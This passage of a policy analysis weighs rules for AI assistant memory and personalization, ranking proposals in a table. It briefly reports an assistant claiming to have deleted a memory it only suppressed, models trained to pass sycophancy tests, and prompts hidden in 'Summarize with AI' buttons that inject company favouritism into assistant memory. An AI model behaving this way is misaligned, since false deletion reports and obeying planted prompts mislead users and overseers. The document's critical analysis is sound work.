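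The proposals that have advanced furthest in Congress concern children. The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would go further than any current product setting. It would require the FTC to bar companies from using a known minor's personal data to affect an answer, unless the company had collected it recently and in the same session. Even within one long conversation, a company would eventually have to stop using personal data from the earliest messages. The bill would also ban advertising to minors, profiling them, and training models on their data.

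EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee advanced the bill on 5 August after weakening it, including by removing individuals' right to sue. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances KOSA and Children’s AI Safety Bills*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, adds that members voted 15 to 13 to remove a 30-day cap on memory. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, thought a fixed limit was too rigid and wanted parents to be able to choose longer memory. The bill as introduced had let the FTC set the period, so the 30-day figure must come from a later draft. In August the bill still needed votes in both chambers, according to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*.

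A second bill, the CHATBOT Act, relies on parents. Teenagers could have an account linked to a family account, and those without a linked account would get the most protective settings and be unable to change them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) promises time and memory limits "without impacting chatbot functionality". Memory limits would probably affect functionality, though, since assistants without memory do worse on questions that depend on the user. For example, a 15-year-old who has explained a learning difficulty would have to explain it again.

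The committee's reason for the limits is that long conversations make chatbots drift into unsafe behaviour. That is a reason to limit the length of a conversation, as Markey's bill does, but it does not by itself justify erasing what a teenager said in earlier ones. Nearly all the experiments on memory and sycophancy used adults or invented users, so the case for treating minors differently rests more on their vulnerability than on measured differences in the answers.

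The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes rules that apply only to minors because companies would have to check every user's age, and collect more data to do so. It wants the same privacy protections for all users. It also warns that rules about design invite First Amendment challenges, and notes that federal courts have largely blocked similar state laws. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that prescribing family accounts in detail would fix one product design in law.

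The burden thus falls partly on adults, who might have to identify themselves before asking a question they would rather ask anonymously. Compliance is also hard to check. A tester can open an account as a 14-year-old and inspect the settings, but that won't show how many real 14-year-olds the company has classified as adults.

### A clean mode under one standard name

As of late 2026, ChatGPT's Unpersonalized temporary chat drops the user's standing instructions and Claude's incognito chat keeps them, but users can't tell this from the names. A standard clean mode would use no memory, past chats, standing instructions, connected apps or inferred interests. It would use only the company's system prompt and the current conversation, apart from any safety exception that the company discloses.

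This proposal follows mainly from the evidence on how memory changes answers. New America recommends something similar, "memory-free" modes for health care, law and government services. Those are also the settings where a missing fact can do the most harm, so a clean mode should be optional and come with a reminder to include relevant facts.

The name of a private mode matters because people overestimate the protection these modes give. In 2018, Wu and colleagues showed 460 people browsers' explanations of private browsing. Afterwards, 56% still believed that in private mode Google wouldn't save the search history of someone signed in to a Google account, and 27% thought the mode gave better protection against viruses.

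Users sued Google over such a misunderstanding in 2020, because it had kept collecting data about them in Incognito, the private mode of its Chrome browser. Google had warned them in a notice that websites might still see their activity, but the notice did not name Google. In a settlement made public in April 2024, Google agreed to delete or anonymize billions of records, rewrite the notice and block third-party cookies in Incognito by default for five years. It paid the users no damages, though individuals could still sue.

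A misleading name for this mode would confuse more people if every assistant adopted it. If users take "clean" to mean private, they will disclose things in that mode that the company keeps for 30 days or longer. A name such as "no personal context" describes what the assistant reads without implying anything about storage. Because storage and personalization are separate, users should also be able to save a clean chat without making it available to memory, as zhuxioangkai asked of OpenAI.

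OpenAI and Google have already built most of this, so it would take little engineering. Competitors would need more time to agree on a definition than to do the programming.

To check the mode, a tester plants a different harmless detail in each source: an instruction to end every reply with the word "marmalade", two invented cats in memory, and a fake booking in Gmail. The mode has failed if any of these details appears in a clean chat. Material from these sources may still influence an answer without appearing in it, so an auditor should also inspect the text the software sends to the model.

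### Repeating an answer without personal context

Gemini's "Try without personalization" button already does roughly what this proposal requires. It appeals to people who would never plan a test, because they see it when they have a reason to doubt the answer in front of them.

Answers vary by chance, so a single repetition can mislead, and users can easily keep pressing the button until they get a verdict they like. Showing two unpersonalized answers next to the personalized one would reveal some of this random variation, but would require three times as much computing as a single answer.

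In a long conversation, the button should also let the user send the last question without the earlier messages, after adding any facts the question needs.

A regulator can see immediately whether the button exists and can use planted details to test whether it works. No published study seems to show how people use the button or whether seeing both answers changes their minds.

### A notice of the personal facts used

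Assistants could show users which facts about them they used in a response, since users can't object to a fact if they don't know that the assistant used it. ChatGPT's Sources panel and Perplexity's list of memories are early versions of this. *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), treats users' awareness of when and how their experiences are personalized as one way that systems differ.

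Under OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, the model should work context into its answers silently or naturally where possible. This makes the answers read better, since a vegetarian doesn't need a reminder of their diet at the start of every recipe, but it also makes it harder for users to tell what shaped an answer. Showing the context in a panel beside the answer avoids this conflict because the answer itself doesn't change.

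People pay attention to some warnings, and design seems to make a difference. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Constant notices do lose their effect, and critics can point to cookie banners, which most people click away.

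An assistant could list routine facts in a panel and show a visible notice only when an answer uses stored opinions, hopes or judgements of character. A notice such as "This answer used: believes the meal-kit company will succeed" would be useful to the founder. Software would have to sort the entries and would sometimes misclassify them.

The rule should require companies to list the facts that their software put into the context window, which they can record, rather than the facts that influenced the answer, which they may not be able to identify honestly. Auditors could then compare the list shown to users with the company's logs. Outsiders could do only part of this check, by giving the assistant a detail and later asking a question that should bring it up.

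### A complete list of stored inferences

New America wants memory dashboards that let users view, edit or delete stored information across different services. It puts visibility ahead of portability because people can't make sense of moving data they have never seen. Winters and colleagues would give users access to their chat logs and personal data at any time, in a format that people and machines can read. Claude's Topics page is the closest existing product, while OpenAI acknowledges that its summary leaves things out.

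One reason to list every memory entry is that outsiders write to memory too, and users can't delete an entry from a list that doesn't show it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first.

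When a user deletes a memory, the system also has to remove it. Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes 2025 tests by CDT's AI Governance Lab in which a system sometimes reported that it had removed a memory, but further prompting showed that it was only suppressing it. A reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and could not. At the time, xAI's system prompt told Grok never to confirm to users that it had changed or forgotten a memory. Bogen calls this instruction a "band-aid" for the difficulty of making sure an AI system has forgotten something.

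Even a complete list of stored inferences can omit important ones that the model makes while answering. If the software fetches 20 old messages, for example, the model can infer that the user, a company founder, wants to resign, and use that inference in its answer without storing it. Showing all stored inferences in one place also creates a privacy risk at home, because a partner could read them on an unlocked phone.

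Companies that keep memory as separate entries can comply with little work. A system like OpenAI's dreaming may require more, because details can come from sources the summary doesn't show individually. Users can compare the list with their data export, but only an auditor with access to the company's storage can confirm that both are complete.

### Separate switches for memory, training and advertising

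Someone who wants an assistant to remember an allergy shouldn't have to let the company train on their chats or use them to target ads. Winters and colleagues would require companies to get adults' consent before training on their chats, and would forbid worse service for those who refuse. They would also ban the use of chats to choose ads, with no setting for users to allow it. When Meta announced that it would use AI chats for advertising, EPIC (2025) objected in a letter that this was part of a broader effort to gather more user data.

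The ban would be expensive. OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and some of that money helps pay for free accounts. A switch is a cheaper compromise, and Google's decision in November to separate chat history from training shows that companies can offer these settings separately. Users already get lost among switches, for example when they try to disconnect Copilot from Bing and Edge, and adding more could make this worse. Three switches on one page would be easier to manage than several pages with one each.

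Only the memory switch directly affects the slant of an answer. The case for the training and advertising switches rests on privacy and the companies' incentives. Outsiders can see whether the switches exist and can test the advertising switch by comparing accounts, but they can't tell whether one person's chats were used to train a model.

### Published tests with memory on

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to respect users' judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec now lists human agency among its five values, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The text Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It says the model should point out consequences the user has overlooked, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision.

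In an earlier edition, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI made a promise even more relevant to memory. Personalization in ChatGPT would never override any principle ranked above a "guideline", the weakest kind of default. Objectivity ranks higher, so a user's profile should not have changed the substance of an answer on a contested question.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. An assistant would fail that standard if a user's hope stored in its memory led it to judge the user's business more favorably and it didn't say so.

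A company could check these promises by running the paired test on its own assistant and publishing the result. The natural place to publish it would be the system card, the report that companies release with a new model. Bogen observed in 2025 that evaluations typically tested models in isolation, which misses risks that arise only when a model has access to a person's accumulated data. It is unclear whether any system card has since reported sycophancy with a user's memory turned on.

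A company that tests its own model can choose easy questions, or train the model to pass a known test without stopping it from flattering users in other conversations. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an independent group keep some of the questions secret from the company. Tests with invented user profiles may also give different results from tests with real ones. Using real profiles would require volunteers to donate their histories, and a secure way to use them. Access would also need legal backing. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook, citing privacy, disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying personalized advertising.

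Published tests would cost a large company a trivial amount compared with training a model. They should also appeal to people who, like ITIF, want the law to address outcomes rather than features, since a regulator can't act on a harmful outcome that no one measures. The model bill would require companies to publish quarterly risk assessments covering death, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and adding a measure of slanted answers would take one more paragraph in the bill.

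### Narrow and disclosed safety exceptions

Most proposals make exceptions for safety. Winters and colleagues exclude safety work from their limits on emotional profiling. The U.S. Senate bill on minors would let companies process personal data to find and address "risks of harm to users". EFF calls this exception vague, and companies could read it broadly. For example, an assistant might classify a founder's plan to live on savings as a financial risk and keep a note about it.

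A narrower rule would name the subjects that notes may cover, as OpenAI does for its safety summaries, and set a maximum retention period. It would also require companies to disclose whether a clean or temporary chat can produce a note and how often notes affected replies in the past year. Publishing a yearly total would not reveal the triggers.

Deciding whether to tell the individual is harder. Someone who was suicidal in June may be upset to learn in October that the assistant kept a note, or may want to correct it. A reasonable compromise would be to give the individual access after a delay, with an exception for threats to others, though staff would have to spend some time on disputes.

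Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because they would have to imitate a crisis to trigger the system, and a guarded reply could have other causes. Checking it requires an auditor inside the company.

### Which rules to adopt first

This section ranks rules by how strong the evidence is that they would help people get answers that aren't influenced by their profile, and by how easily someone outside the company could check compliance. Someone mainly concerned with privacy would rank the separate switches higher. Safety exceptions come last because they are so hard to check, although a mistake there could be fatal.

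The clean mode comes before the default because it takes nothing away from people who like memory. But it depends on users knowing when to open it, so the question at first use comes next. New America admits that platforms may resist or co-opt such standards and that policymakers may lack the will to enforce them, which is another reason to start with rules that a tester with a new account can check in an afternoon.

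| Proposal | Evidence that it would help | Can outsiders check it? | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean mode, one name | Strong: memory changes answers, and people misread private modes | Mostly, with planted details | Users may forget to supply an important fact |
| 2. Memory off until chosen | Strong on the power of defaults; weaker on whether "off" is better for most people | Yes, with a new account | Some people miss a feature they would like |
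| 3. Published tests with memory on | Strong on the need; untried as a rule | Partly, by repeating the tests | Companies may train for the test |
| 4. No stored politics or religion without opt-in | Moderate: one small study found mirroring | Yes for explicit entries, hard for guesses | False reassurance |
| 5. Button to repeat without personal context | Moderate in principle; no studies of its use | Yes | Chance differences can mislead |
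| 6. Complete list of stored inferences | Moderate: hidden and planted entries exist | Partly | Misses conclusions drawn on the spot |
| 7. Notice of personal facts used | Mixed: people heed some notices and ignore others | Partly; auditors can compare logs | Clutter |
| 8. Separate switches | Weak for answers, stronger for privacy | The switches, yes; training, no | Lost advertising revenue and training data |
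| 9. Stricter defaults for minors | Thin: few experiments involve minors | Only the settings | Age checks for everyone |
| 10. Narrow safety exceptions | Thin: little public data | Hardly at all | Possible help to people who want to evade them |
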